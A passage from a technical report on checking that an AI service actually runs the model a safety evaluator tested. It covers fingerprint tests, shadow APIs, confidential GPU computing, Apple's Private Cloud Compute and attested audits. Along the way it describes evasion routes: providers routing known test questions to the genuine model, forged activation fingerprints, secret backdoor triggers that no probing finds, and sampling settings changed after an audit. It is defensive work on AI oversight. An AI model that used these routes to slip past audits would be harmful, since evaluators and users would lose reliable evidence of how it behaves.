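where surprise is high if the answer contains tokens that the claimed model would rarely choose. An honest provider's settings tend to shift *z* for the whole batch, so the method finds the temperature that brings the average *z* back to zero. It then counts the answers with *z* still above 3. A few very odd answers in an otherwise normal batch suggest that another model wrote them.

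When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, *API-TAIL* detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It wrongly flagged each of 26 endpoints that ran the model they named in at most 6.9% of audits. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took up to eight minutes on one GPU. The company that developed API-TAIL also ran an adapted version of Model Equality Testing for comparison, which detected none of the 10% substitutions it was tested on. API-TAIL performed worst when Qwen3.6-27B replaced its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. With long answers generated at default settings, it detected one deployment of the older model at most 7% of the time, even when that deployment answered 25% of 400 requests. The two releases could still differ in how they handle harmful requests.

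API-TAIL needs the model's weights, but some newer tests work on closed models because they use the maker's own API as the reference. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colors. Models choose some options more often than others, and these preferences differ between models. With five such questions and 250 requests, the test had high detection rates across 240 pairs of models. Each audit cost an estimated $0.003 to $0.048 once the reference answers had been collected. *KBF* (2026) tests which facts a model can recall at the edge of its knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions tested and flagged none of 16 unaltered endpoints.

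Miao and colleagues warn that a service running the right model can still fail their test if a setting or the system prompt has changed. That would be a false alarm for someone who only wants to know which model is running. The tutor's developer may still want to know about the change, because an evaluation done with one system prompt may not hold with another.

Some resellers appear to sell one model under another's name. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. Researchers had used them in 187 academic papers. The team tested 24 endpoints from three of these services with a fingerprinting tool, and 11 appeared to be running a different model from the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.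 In controlled trials, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of cases where the model matched its label, so false positives would explain about one of the 11.

All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test but scored about 37% on a medical exam, compared with 84% for Google's own API. They also responded differently to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. Under one jailbreak, the official model had a harmfulness score of 0.90 out of 1, and the resold versions scored about 0.67. The researchers could not determine the cause. A safety evaluation run through one of these services would have made Gemini look safer than it was, and the fingerprint test would not have revealed the problem.

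### Watching for changes

A developer who buys a closed model from its maker can at least watch for changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this by finding prompts where two tokens are tied for the most likely next one. A slight change to the model can break the tie, so the developer sends these prompts regularly and watches for a shift in the answers. The researchers put the cost at one-thirtieth that of existing methods.

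*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used the probabilities that some services return with their answers. It detected a change in xAI's Grok 4 between July and October 2025, and one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure between June and December. A detected change is a good reason to repeat a safety evaluation, although it may be harmless. Finding no change is less informative, because the service may already have differed from the evaluated model when tracking began.

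### Why the same model gives different results on different GPUs

An auditor with the weights can try turning off the randomness, running the same prompt on the service and a local copy, and checking whether the answers are identical. Cai and colleagues tried this with two open models and 100 prompts, and the services' answers never exactly matched the local copy's.

The main reason is rounding. A GPU adds up thousands of products to calculate each value, and the order of the additions affects the result. For example, the bfloat16 format can represent only the even numbers between 256 and 512, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. GPUs often keep extra digits during a sum, which reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

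The order in which a server adds numbers affects how the results are rounded, and it depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many other requests the server is processing. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different answers. Special software can make the results repeatable on fixed hardware, but a customer rarely knows what hardware a provider uses.

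Auditors can reduce the problem by feeding the provider's finished answer into their own copy of the model and checking each token given the ones before it. One different token then doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. This is also several times faster than generating the answer, because the GPU can process all the tokens at once.

### What a provider could reveal

Token probabilities make this check much more sensitive because they can reveal a change even when the text is the same. Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest software evidence available. However, the customer needs a copy of the model, and the provider has to supply the probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned up to 20 probabilities per token and Anthropic's returned none.

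A provider could also send a fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate values it calculates while producing an answer. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed to store all the values.

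The auditor recalculates the values and checks how many have a different exponent (the part of the number that sets its scale). Unaltered runs on different GPUs and software differed in at most 28 of the 128 values, and the method rejects any run with more than 38 differences. A hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67 values, and a different model changed at least 125. The method made no errors in these experiments. For a model with 13 billion weights, making the fingerprint added 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking it took 81 milliseconds.

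Ong and colleagues acknowledge that light fine-tuning and minor prompt changes are harder to detect. The single-fact edits described earlier would probably also go undetected unless the auditor checked an answer about the edited subject.

Karvonen and colleagues point out another weakness of activation fingerprints. A provider could write any text it liked, run it through the correct model and send the resulting fingerprint. This wouldn't save a provider money, because it would still have to run the expensive model, but it would suit an attacker who wants to give students dangerous answers and doesn't mind the cost.

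DiFR's main method checks how the provider chose each token. Inference software commonly adds a random number to each candidate token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can repeat the choice with a trusted copy of the model. In the researchers' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When a token doesn't match, the auditor measures how far its total falls below that of the trusted copy's choice, and averages these gaps over many tokens. A forged answer would contain many tokens with large gaps.

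With 300 tokens, a batch from a model compressed to 4 bits looked more suspicious than an honest batch over 99.9% of the time. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method adds no overhead for the provider and requires the auditor to run one pass through the model. A variant that compares activations needed two tokens to detect 4-bit compression, but it doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens.

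Both versions require the weights, so outsiders can use them only on open models, though the makers of closed models could use them to check their own servers. Few services let customers control the seed as the method requires, but no seed is needed when the randomness is off. Karvonen and colleagues checked five services offering Llama 3.1 8B this way in November 2025. Groq and SiliconFlow came close to the precision they advertised. The other three differed more, and at least two of them were using an older conversation template. A dishonest provider could pass this check by serving the correct model only when a customer turns the randomness off.

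### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof of inference would let a provider prove mathematically, without revealing the model's weights, that an answer came from a certain calculation. The customer could check the proof without a copy of the model. The provider could attach a proof to every answer, so the customer could detect even a rare alteration.

However, a basic proof shows only that some set of secret weights produces the output, as *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out. The provider must also commit in advance to one set of weights, using something like a hash. *NanoZK* (2026) includes a step that checks this commitment against the announced model. Someone the customer trusts must still confirm that the safety evaluator tested those same weights.

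The main obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* measured a leading system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion weights. A proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. For a model with 13 billion weights, Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds per proof. If every token needs its own proof, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. The lighter protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* takes milliseconds, but it checks only one path through the network at a time and reveals the weights along it. All of these figures come from models smaller than the leading commercial ones.

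### How many probes are enough

Without such proofs, an auditor has to sample. Let *q* again be the share of requests that an altered system answers, and suppose the auditor recognizes every altered answer. If each probe has the same independent chance of reaching the altered system, the probability that *n* probes all miss it is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

If a service alters a fraction *q* = 1% of its answers, an auditor who sends 300 probes has a 0.99^300, or about 5%, chance of seeing no altered answers. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires roughly 3/*q* probes, or 30 for *q* = 10%, 300 for 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. That is affordable, since Miao and colleagues paid less than five cents for 250 requests.

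Real audits do worse because altered answers often look normal. If the auditor recognizes only one in ten, the chance that 300 probes reveal nothing rises from 5% to 74%. Unaltered answers also sometimes look odd, so one odd answer can't justify an accusation. In one API-TAIL setting, an alarm required more than 7 odd answers out of 200. When the older Qwen release answered 5% of the requests, about ten of its answers reached the auditor, but the test detected the substitution only 9% of the time. Probes may not be independent either. During Anthropic's faults in 2025, for example, the routing tended to send a user back to the same server.

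More probes help with all of this, unless the provider or an intruder keeps the auditor's requests away from the altered system. If that system answers 1% of all requests but none from the auditor's account, *q* is zero for the auditor, and the chance of missing the alteration, (1 − 0)^*n*, is 1 however large *n* is. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognizes well-known test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents another detection method but leaves open how well it would work against a provider that knows the method and reroutes selected prompts.

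A rare trigger has the same effect, since Su and colleagues proved that no number of probes is enough if none of them contains the trigger. If the trigger is a secret phrase, an auditor has no realistic chance of guessing it. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences, so an auditor trying them at random would need about three trillion probes for a 95% chance of success.

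A developer using an open model can avoid sending recognizable probes by checking the tutor's real traffic. API-TAIL and DiFR both work on answers to ordinary questions, so the developer could save the students' conversations and later run them through a trusted copy of the model. The provider could not serve the correct model only to the audit, because the audit would use the students' own conversations. Checking every conversation would include any that contained a secret trigger, but the student would already have read the answer, and a short altered answer might not stand out from the rounding noise. With a closed model, the developer has no trusted copy to run and would need evidence from inside the provider's server, such as hardware attestation.

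## Confidential inference on GPUs and in Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The chemistry tutor's developer can get evidence from inside a provider's server only if the provider has built its service to supply it. The white paper by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic gives a reference design for such a service, but does not describe how Anthropic serves Claude. The design assumes that the model owner, the user and the cloud company do not trust one another, and that an attacker may control everything on the server outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), the part that hardware isolates.

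### From starting the machine to answering a question

The service runs in a confidential virtual machine, which is a virtual machine inside a TEE. The cloud company's hypervisor still creates the machine and gives it processor time, but the CPU encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. The host's operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud company's staff therefore can't read that memory. The cloud company can still switch the server off, so everyone has to trust it to keep the service running. It also chooses which software to start, but it would gain nothing yet from starting an altered version, because the software is a general program for loading and running models and contains no secrets at this stage.

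When the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software, called a measurement. The host can load altered software, but its hash won't match the original's. Everyone still has to trust whoever built the original. If the model owner built it, the user can't tell whether it also sends conversations to the model owner. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which compiling the same source code always produces an identical file. Each party can then read the code, compile it and compare the result's hash with the measurement, instead of relying on the model owner's description of the program.

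Next, the machine checks its GPU, because the cloud's staff could have attached one with altered firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces this check on NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA fixes a unique secret key in each GPU at the factory. The GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to make a second key, which it uses to sign a report containing 64 measurement records. A program in the virtual machine traces the signature back to NVIDIA's root certificate, checks with NVIDIA whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. This detects firmware that cloud staff have altered, but it offers no protection against NVIDIA, which makes the chip, signs the firmware and supplies the reference values.

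The weights are still encrypted at this point, and a key service holds the key to them. The virtual machine creates a fresh pair of keys, puts the public key in its signed report, and sends that report to the key service along with the GPU's. If both reports match the approved measurements, the service encrypts the weights' key with the fresh public key and sends it back. The host passes these messages along but can't read the weights' key.

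Whether this shuts out the cloud's staff depends on who runs the key service. Using the cloud company's own service is most convenient, but then the company could decrypt the weights, and so could anyone who took over the model owner's administrator account and edited the access policy. A model owner can instead run the service on its own machines, if it has the skill to build one securely, or run it inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves the TEE. In every case, someone has to keep the list of approved measurements up to date. If a software version with a known flaw stays on the list, an attacker who controls the host can start that version, let it collect the key and use the flaw to steal the weights.

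The virtual machine then copies the encrypted weights from ordinary storage, decrypts them in its protected memory and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link. The cloud's staff can delete the stored file but can't read it. The user still has to trust that the model owner encrypted the right model.

Finally, the user's software checks the machine's signed report and encrypts the question with the report's public key, so that only the attested machine can read it. The white paper also describes a simpler version, in which the cloud company decrypts each question before passing it to the TEE. This version keeps the weights secret but lets the cloud company read or rewrite the questions and answers. The tutor's developer would then have little reason to trust an answer, even if the right model was running in the TEE.

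### What NVIDIA's GPUs encrypt

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It requires a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, such as one created with Intel TDX or AMD SEV. Some of the protection comes from encryption and some only from blocking access.

| Location | Protection |
|---|---|
| The virtual machine's main memory | The CPU encrypts it |
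| The link between CPU and GPU | The two ends encrypt the data, but some details about the messages remain readable |
| The GPU's memory | A firewall keeps the host out, but the contents are unencrypted |
| The GPU's control registers (its internal settings) | The firewall hides nearly all of them from the host |
| The links between GPUs in one server | Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts the traffic |

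Sources disagree about whether data in the GPU's memory are encrypted. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that they are. Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be unencrypted there for the GPU to work on them. Gu and colleagues are more reliable on this point because they studied the security design, though on the older H100. Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection worked and measured how fast the GPUs ran with it.

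The difference matters for Rowhammer because, if the weights are unencrypted, the operator can't use encryption to detect a flipped bit and still depends on error-correcting memory. Confidential computing does address the attack that Eclypsium demonstrated. A compromised network card can't write directly to the virtual machine's private memory, and the firewall blocks the host from accessing the GPU's private memory.

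### Speed and the number of GPUs

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same server with confidential computing on and off. The server had eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, from the Blackwell generation.

| Task | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answering questions on one GPU, with standard software | 35–39% |
| The same, with adapted software and settings | Under 1% |
| Answering questions on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
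| Answering questions on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The large figure in the first row comes mostly from how the CPU submits work to the GPU. Submitting one piece of work takes about 3.5 microseconds normally, but 15.7 with confidential computing on, because the command must pass through an encrypted channel. In a test that imitated one step of a language model, submitting 181 pieces of work separately took 2.6 milliseconds without confidential computing and 6.4 with it. When the researchers recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it at once, it took 2.50 milliseconds without and 2.59 with. A company that turns on confidential computing without adapting its software could therefore easily conclude that the protection slows its models too much.

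The overhead also rises with the amount of encrypted traffic between GPUs, and large models need several GPUs. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which 40 billion 16-bit weights would fill, leaving no room for conversations. Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time because their H100 server didn't support confidential computing across several. Blackwell supports it across GPUs in the same server, with some restrictions. For example, the GPUs can't use a hardware feature that sends the same data to many GPUs at once. Asad and Grunseid did not measure models spread over several servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently.

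NVIDIA also turns off detailed performance tracing in confidential mode because traces could leak protected data. This would hinder engineers looking for an intermittent fault like Anthropic's compiler bug in 2025. They could try to reproduce the fault on an unprotected server, but it might not appear there.

### What IBM and Ohio State researchers could verify

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, presented their study at the MLSys conference in 2026. NVIDIA has published source code for some of its drivers, but not for its GPU firmware or much of CUDA, the software that programs use to run calculations on its GPUs. The team therefore had to work out much of the design from patents and the messages passing between components.

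The researchers confirmed that the firewall hides most of the GPU's control registers. A program that imitated a hostile host tried to read about 4.2 million locations. With confidential computing on, 99.78% of them returned zero, and 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA doesn't document what those 1,042 locations do, so the researchers couldn't rule out that some are useful to an attacker. They asked the company to explain them.

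The team also examined six routes that data take between the CPU and the GPU. On the route that carries commands to the GPU's control processor, NVIDIA encrypts the commands but not the markers that record which command comes next. A hostile host could change these markers to repeat, reorder or skip commands. This partial loss of integrity would probably be more useful for making a model malfunction than for controlling its output.

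The route through CUDA is the most important one for a safety evaluation because it carries the weights and the code that uses them. CUDA's key components are closed, so the researchers could not assess the route's security and could only infer what NVIDIA must be encrypting for the design to work. The GPU's signed report shows that the GPU is running firmware NVIDIA approved, but it doesn't show that NVIDIA's software is free of mistakes. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

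### Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips

Google's Private AI Compute is a confidential service, running on Google's TPUs, that lets mobile devices send requests to Gemini models in the cloud. NCC Group (2025), a security company, reviewed parts of it, including the transparency log and the settings for administrators' access. Google describes this outside review as a first step and plans to add ways for others to verify the service. At its first release, then, users had to rely largely on NCC Group's opinion.

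The protection available for Amazon's Trainium chips starts with the Nitro System, the technology beneath Amazon's cloud servers. Amazon designed it to keep its own staff from accessing customers' machines, and NCC Group has reviewed that claim too. AMD's SEV protects virtual machines on AMD's CPUs. Google uses SEV in a confidential service that pairs AMD CPUs with NVIDIA GPUs. Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced the service as a preview in *Verifiable, private AI*.

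SEV and Amazon's CPU enclaves don't by themselves give a customer a signed report from an AI accelerator. For accelerators without confidential features, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest letting only the protected virtual machine access the accelerator. They warn that this is not fully secure, partly because the data travel to the accelerator unencrypted. A customer whose model runs on Trainium or on AMD's GPUs should therefore ask whether the attestation covers the accelerator or only the machine it is attached to.

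### How an iPhone checks Apple's servers

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The device checks each server before sending it anything. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the process.

Apple publishes measurements of all the software its servers run. It records them in a transparency log, a public list that it can add to but not secretly edit. Each server uses a signed report to prove which software it is running. The user's device encrypts the request only for servers whose measurements appear in the log, so a server running unlisted software can't read it.

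Transparency logs usually store their entries in a tree of hashes. The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies one neighboring hash from each level of the tree, or about 20 hashes for a million entries. The operator can prove in a similar way that today's log still contains everything in last month's.

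The log makes it hard for Apple, or someone who has stolen its signing keys, to prepare special software for one person. The targeted phone would accept that software only if its measurement was in the log, where researchers could see it. Someone who controlled the log could try to show the phone a different version from the one the public sees, so outsiders need to compare copies. Apple's research tools let them check the log's consistency and run the server software on a Mac, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024).

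Apple left out remote shells, which administrators normally use to log in to a server and run commands. An engineer who wants to change something during an outage has to release new software, and its measurement goes in the log. The servers run only code that Apple has signed, and Apple protects the model files against alteration the same way it protects its system software.

Private Cloud Compute also limits the harm from a single compromised server. A relay run by another company hides the device's IP address, and Apple's routing software receives nothing that identifies the user. An attacker therefore can't easily steer a chosen person's requests to an altered server, which was the worst case in the earlier chemistry tutor example.

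Users still have to trust Apple. Apple writes the software on the phone that performs the check. It also allows itself up to 90 days after logging a measurement to publish the corresponding software, so phones may use software that no outsider has yet inspected. Because of the log, Apple can't later hide that the software existed, which should deter deliberate abuse but doesn't prevent mistakes. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in Private Cloud Compute for which Apple paid the discoverer $150,000. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) reports that the flaw could let an attacker write files with full administrative privileges. The phone's check can't reveal such a flaw, because the flawed software is itself in the log.

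### Moving the service to Google's data centers

Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple's own chips. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would also run in Google's data centers, on servers with Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model the new Siri uses there has 1.2 trillion weights and is built on Google's Gemini technology. Even at one byte per weight, it would need at least seven B200 GPUs, so the service depends on confidential computing across several GPUs.

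Apple adds protections beyond the TEE. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the company's rules about published software and administrators' access also cover the firmware and the host's operating system, which an ordinary confidential service treats as untrusted. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) explain in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple wrote open-source software for the host so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google server in the service. For components that could expose users' data, it requires evidence based on at least two roots of trust from independent companies, so an attacker who stole one company's signing key still could not forge all the evidence.

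These measures are stronger than the white paper's basic design, but Apple introduced them gradually during a preview in the summer of 2026, so early users didn't necessarily have all of them.

### Which changes a confidential service would reveal

Most confidential services are meant to keep data secret, whereas the tutor's developer needs to know that the students are using the model the evaluator tested. Confidential computing also provides some protection against alteration, but not against every change that matters to a safety evaluation.

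| Change | Effect in the white paper's design |
|---|---|
| The hypervisor or a network card tries to alter the virtual machine's memory | The hardware blocks or detects it |
| The cloud's staff replace the program that loads the model | The measurement changes, and the key service withholds the key |
| An intruder alters the encrypted weights in storage | Decryption fails, if the encryption method includes an integrity check |
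| The model owner encrypts a different model | The user's check still passes, unless it covers a hash of the weights |
| The model owner changes the system prompt | The user's check still passes, unless the measured software includes the prompt |
| An attacker exploits a flaw in the approved software | The user's check still passes |

The problem in the fourth row is the most serious for safety evaluations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a loading program that works with many models, because it rarely needs to change and the parties can inspect it once. But its measurement is the same whichever model it loads, so a provider could replace the tested model with a cheaper one and the user would still receive a valid report. A fairly simple solution is for the program to hash the weights as it loads them and include the result in the signed report, or to reject any weights that don't match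 a hash built into it.

The same approach would work for the system prompt. If Grok's prompt had been part of the measured software in May 2025, the unauthorized edit would have changed the measurement, and users' software could have refused to connect or at least shown a warning. xAI would also have had to measure any code that could add text to the prompt, since the old instructions reached Grok through such code in July.

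### Whether an API customer could make the same check

A developer who uses an open model can already do much of what an iPhone does. In June 2026 Google released free software for encrypting prompts, with one part for the customer's application and another for the model's server. Lugani and Narjala explain that the application sends its prompt only after verifying that the server is running approved software in a TEE. The tutor's developer could rent a confidential machine with an NVIDIA GPU, include the hash of the published weights in the measured software and have the tutor refuse any other server. Google also lets customers of one of its confidential services have Intel verify the evidence. Customers whose machines have Intel CPUs already have to trust Intel, so this option lets them rely less on Google without having to trust another company.

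With a closed model, the developer needs the provider's help. The provider would have to do four things:

- Run the model, its system prompt and its filters in TEEs, with all of them covered by the measurement.
- List each approved measurement in a public log.
- Let outsiders inspect the software behind each measurement.
- Give customers software that refuses unlisted servers.

Companies will probably object most to the third, since their inference software is a trade secret. They could instead let an auditor inspect it in private and sign the measurement, although customers would then have to trust the auditor. Frequent updates are less of a problem. A company that changes its prompt twice a week would add two entries to the log each week, and developers would know when to repeat their tests. Using several kinds of chip is harder, because the provider needs good attestation on all of them.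 Anthropic, for example, serves some of Claude's users from TPUs.

Secrecy can also conflict with safety. If only the TEE can read a conversation, the provider's staff can't check it for misuse, and any automatic filters have to run inside the TEE. But a customer who cares only about integrity doesn't need this secrecy. The TEE could sign each question and answer with its attested key. The provider could then still read the conversation but couldn't change it unnoticed. Providers should find this easier to accept than giving up all access to their customers' conversations.

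In 2026, Apple's service comes closest to offering such a check for a frontier model, but the check is built into Apple's devices and covers Apple's own service. An app that uses another company's model doesn't automatically get the same protection. A developer asked Apple about this case in the forum thread *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*. The ordinary APIs of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer no such check. If one of these companies began to attest its weights, the tutor's developer would learn the hash of the model in use, but would still need proof that the evaluator had tested the weights with that hash. An attested safety test could perhaps provide that proof.

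## Attestable Audits, a way to tie test results to the deployed model

If an evaluator runs a safety test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the hardware can sign a record of which weights the test used. If the deployed service also runs in a TEE, its hardware can sign a hash of the weights it has loaded, and users can compare that hash with the test record. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a protocol and presents a prototype.

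### How the protocol works

The model provider supplies the weights. The auditor supplies the audit code, which asks the questions and scores the answers, and the dataset of questions, after agreeing on both with a regulator. The provider and the auditor don't have to show each other anything. The audit then has five steps:

1. The TEE starts from a public software image, creates a pair of encryption keys, and publishes a signed statement with the public key and the image's measurement.
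2. The provider and the auditor each check this statement. The provider then encrypts the weights for the TEE, and the auditor encrypts the audit code and dataset.
3. The TEE decrypts everything and runs the audit in a sandbox, which keeps either party's code from interfering with the rest of the software.
4. The audit code produces one overall result, such as the share of harmful answers.
5. The TEE hashes the weights and the audit material, signs the hashes, and publishes them with the result in a public transparency log. It then shuts down.

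Schnabl and colleagues write that the signature also covers the result, but their pseudocode leaves the result out of the signed data. A system built exactly to the pseudocode would let someone publish a false score next to a genuine signature.

When the service starts, its TEE downloads the audit's log entry and includes it in its own signed statement. The provider loads the weights, and the TEE shuts down if their hash differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with a signature that covers the question, the answer, the audit result and the hash of the weights. The user's software checks the signature and looks up the hash in the log. A user who gets a dangerous answer can give the signed record to a regulator as proof of what the audited model wrote.

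The design also gives each user session a fresh TEE with empty memory, so nothing carries over between users. This would put a heavy load on a busy service, because copying even the prototype's small model into the TEE took up to two minutes.

If a model is too large for the auditing TEE, a TEE can first compress its weights and publish a signed record linking the hashes of the full and compressed versions. The provider can then serve the full model and cite an audit of the compressed one. This is risky for a safety test. In the bit-flip experiments by Zahran and colleagues, compressing two altered models to 4 bits undid part of the damage, so an audit of the compressed copies would have made the full models look much safer than they were.

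### The prototype and its cost

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model compressed to 4 bits, in a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's TEE. The researchers used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, XSum for summarizing articles, and ToxicChat for toxic answers. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model outside the enclave and an uncompressed version on a GPU.

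| | Enclave | Same number of CPU cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

If all 500 ToxicChat answers reached the 256-token limit, generating them would take about 19 hours in the enclave, at a cost of about $7, and about 11 minutes on the GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, according to the paper's table. The 21.7-times overhead given in the paper's introduction is for an ordinary CPU compared with the GPU. The differences in toxicity are too small to distinguish from sampling error, since 2.4% is 12 answers out of 500, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

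The prototype's enclaves could not use GPUs, and running on a CPU accounts for most of the overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU version to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. That estimate now looks pessimistic, because Asad and Grunseid measured slowdowns of 3% or less on well-configured confidential GPUs.

Even with better hardware, users would have to trust Amazon, which designs the enclave, signs its measurements and runs the cloud. The researchers suggest repeating the audit on several companies' TEEs, so that users can choose whose signature to believe. But a flaw in any one of those TEEs could then leak the weights and the questions. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in a chip maker, and they have improved quickly. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes an earlier system that handled a model with 400 billion weights but took about 72 times the GPU time normally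 needed to process a prompt. A provider might accept that for spot checks, but is unlikely to accept it for every answer.

### Following the hashes from a test to a conversation

Suppose the hash of the chemistry tutor's model begins with 7c1e, and the hash of the audit code and dataset begins with a90b. The log entry lists model 7c1e, audit a90b and a result of 0.1% harmful answers. A student asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The signed record that comes with the reply contains 7c1e, the question, the answer and the 0.1%. The tutor's software makes four checks:

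- The hardware's signature is valid, and the measurement of the serving software is on the approved list.
- The log has an entry for 7c1e with a result of 0.1%.
- The audit in that entry, a90b, is the one the regulator approved.
- The question and answer in the record are the ones the tutor sent and received.

If all four checks pass, the answer came from the weights that scored 0.1%, assuming nobody has forged the hardware's signature. But a score also depends on how the auditor ran the model. The prototype's ToxicChat test used the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 0.75, so the model chose only among the most likely tokens that together had 75% of the probability. The record for each answer has no field for these settings. Unless the measured software fixes them, the provider can change them and all four checks will still pass.

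Such a change in sampling settings can greatly affect an audit's results. A temperature of *T* makes each token's probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*), where *p* is its probability at temperature 1. Suppose that at temperature 1, the model would begin its answer to a dangerous request with a refusal 98% of the time and with "Sure" 2% of the time. At temperature 0.3, the chance of "Sure" falls to about (0.02/0.98)^(1/0.3), or one in 430,000. A top-p of 0.75 rules it out, because the refusal alone has more than 75% of the probability. The audit would then find no harmful answers to this request, while a service running at temperature 1 without top-p would start to comply 2% of the time.

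Other unmeasured parts break the chain in different places.

| Unmeasured part | What could happen | The link that fails |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Someone adds an instruction, as at xAI in May 2025 | From the score to the answer, because the auditor tested the weights with other instructions |
| Adapter | The server hashes the main weights, then loads extra ones that change the model's behavior | From the model's hash to the weights in use |
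| Filter | The auditor tests the model with a filter, and the provider later turns it off | From the audited answers to the ones users receive |
| Sampling settings | The provider raises the temperature | From the score to the answer |

The remedy is to hash all these parts together, in both the audit and the service, so that any difference shows up as a mismatch. A provider can do this without revealing its system prompt. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a scheme in which the prompt's owner publishes a commitment, which works much like a hash, and users compare it with the hash that the TEE signed. The scheme also lets one hardware signature cover a batch of computations, so frequent signing takes less computation. IETF's *AIR v1* (2026), a draft internet specification, proposes a common format for signed receipts that link each answer to a model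 and a request.

A combined hash creates a problem for the tutor's developer, though, because they write their own system prompt. No auditor will have tested the model with that exact prompt, so the hashes won't match unless the developer pays for an audit of the finished tutor. Alternatively, the provider could keep everything else fixed while the auditor tests a range of typical prompts. This would be cheaper, but the score would be only an estimate for the tutor.

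### Proving that a filter ran

A provider could instead prove only that a particular filter checked each answer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. A public program containing the filter starts in a Nitro Enclave, and the hardware measures it. The developer then loads the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover. Everything the agent receives or sends passes through the public program, and the hardware signs the program's measurement together with a hash of the question and answer. The developer can replace the agent without a new audit because the proof doesn't depend on which agent is running.

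The system made the filters and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Signing an answer took another 98 milliseconds, and checking the signature took five. The enclave needed a machine that cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent. When the researchers altered the filter's code, the signed document or the answer, the check detected the change every time.

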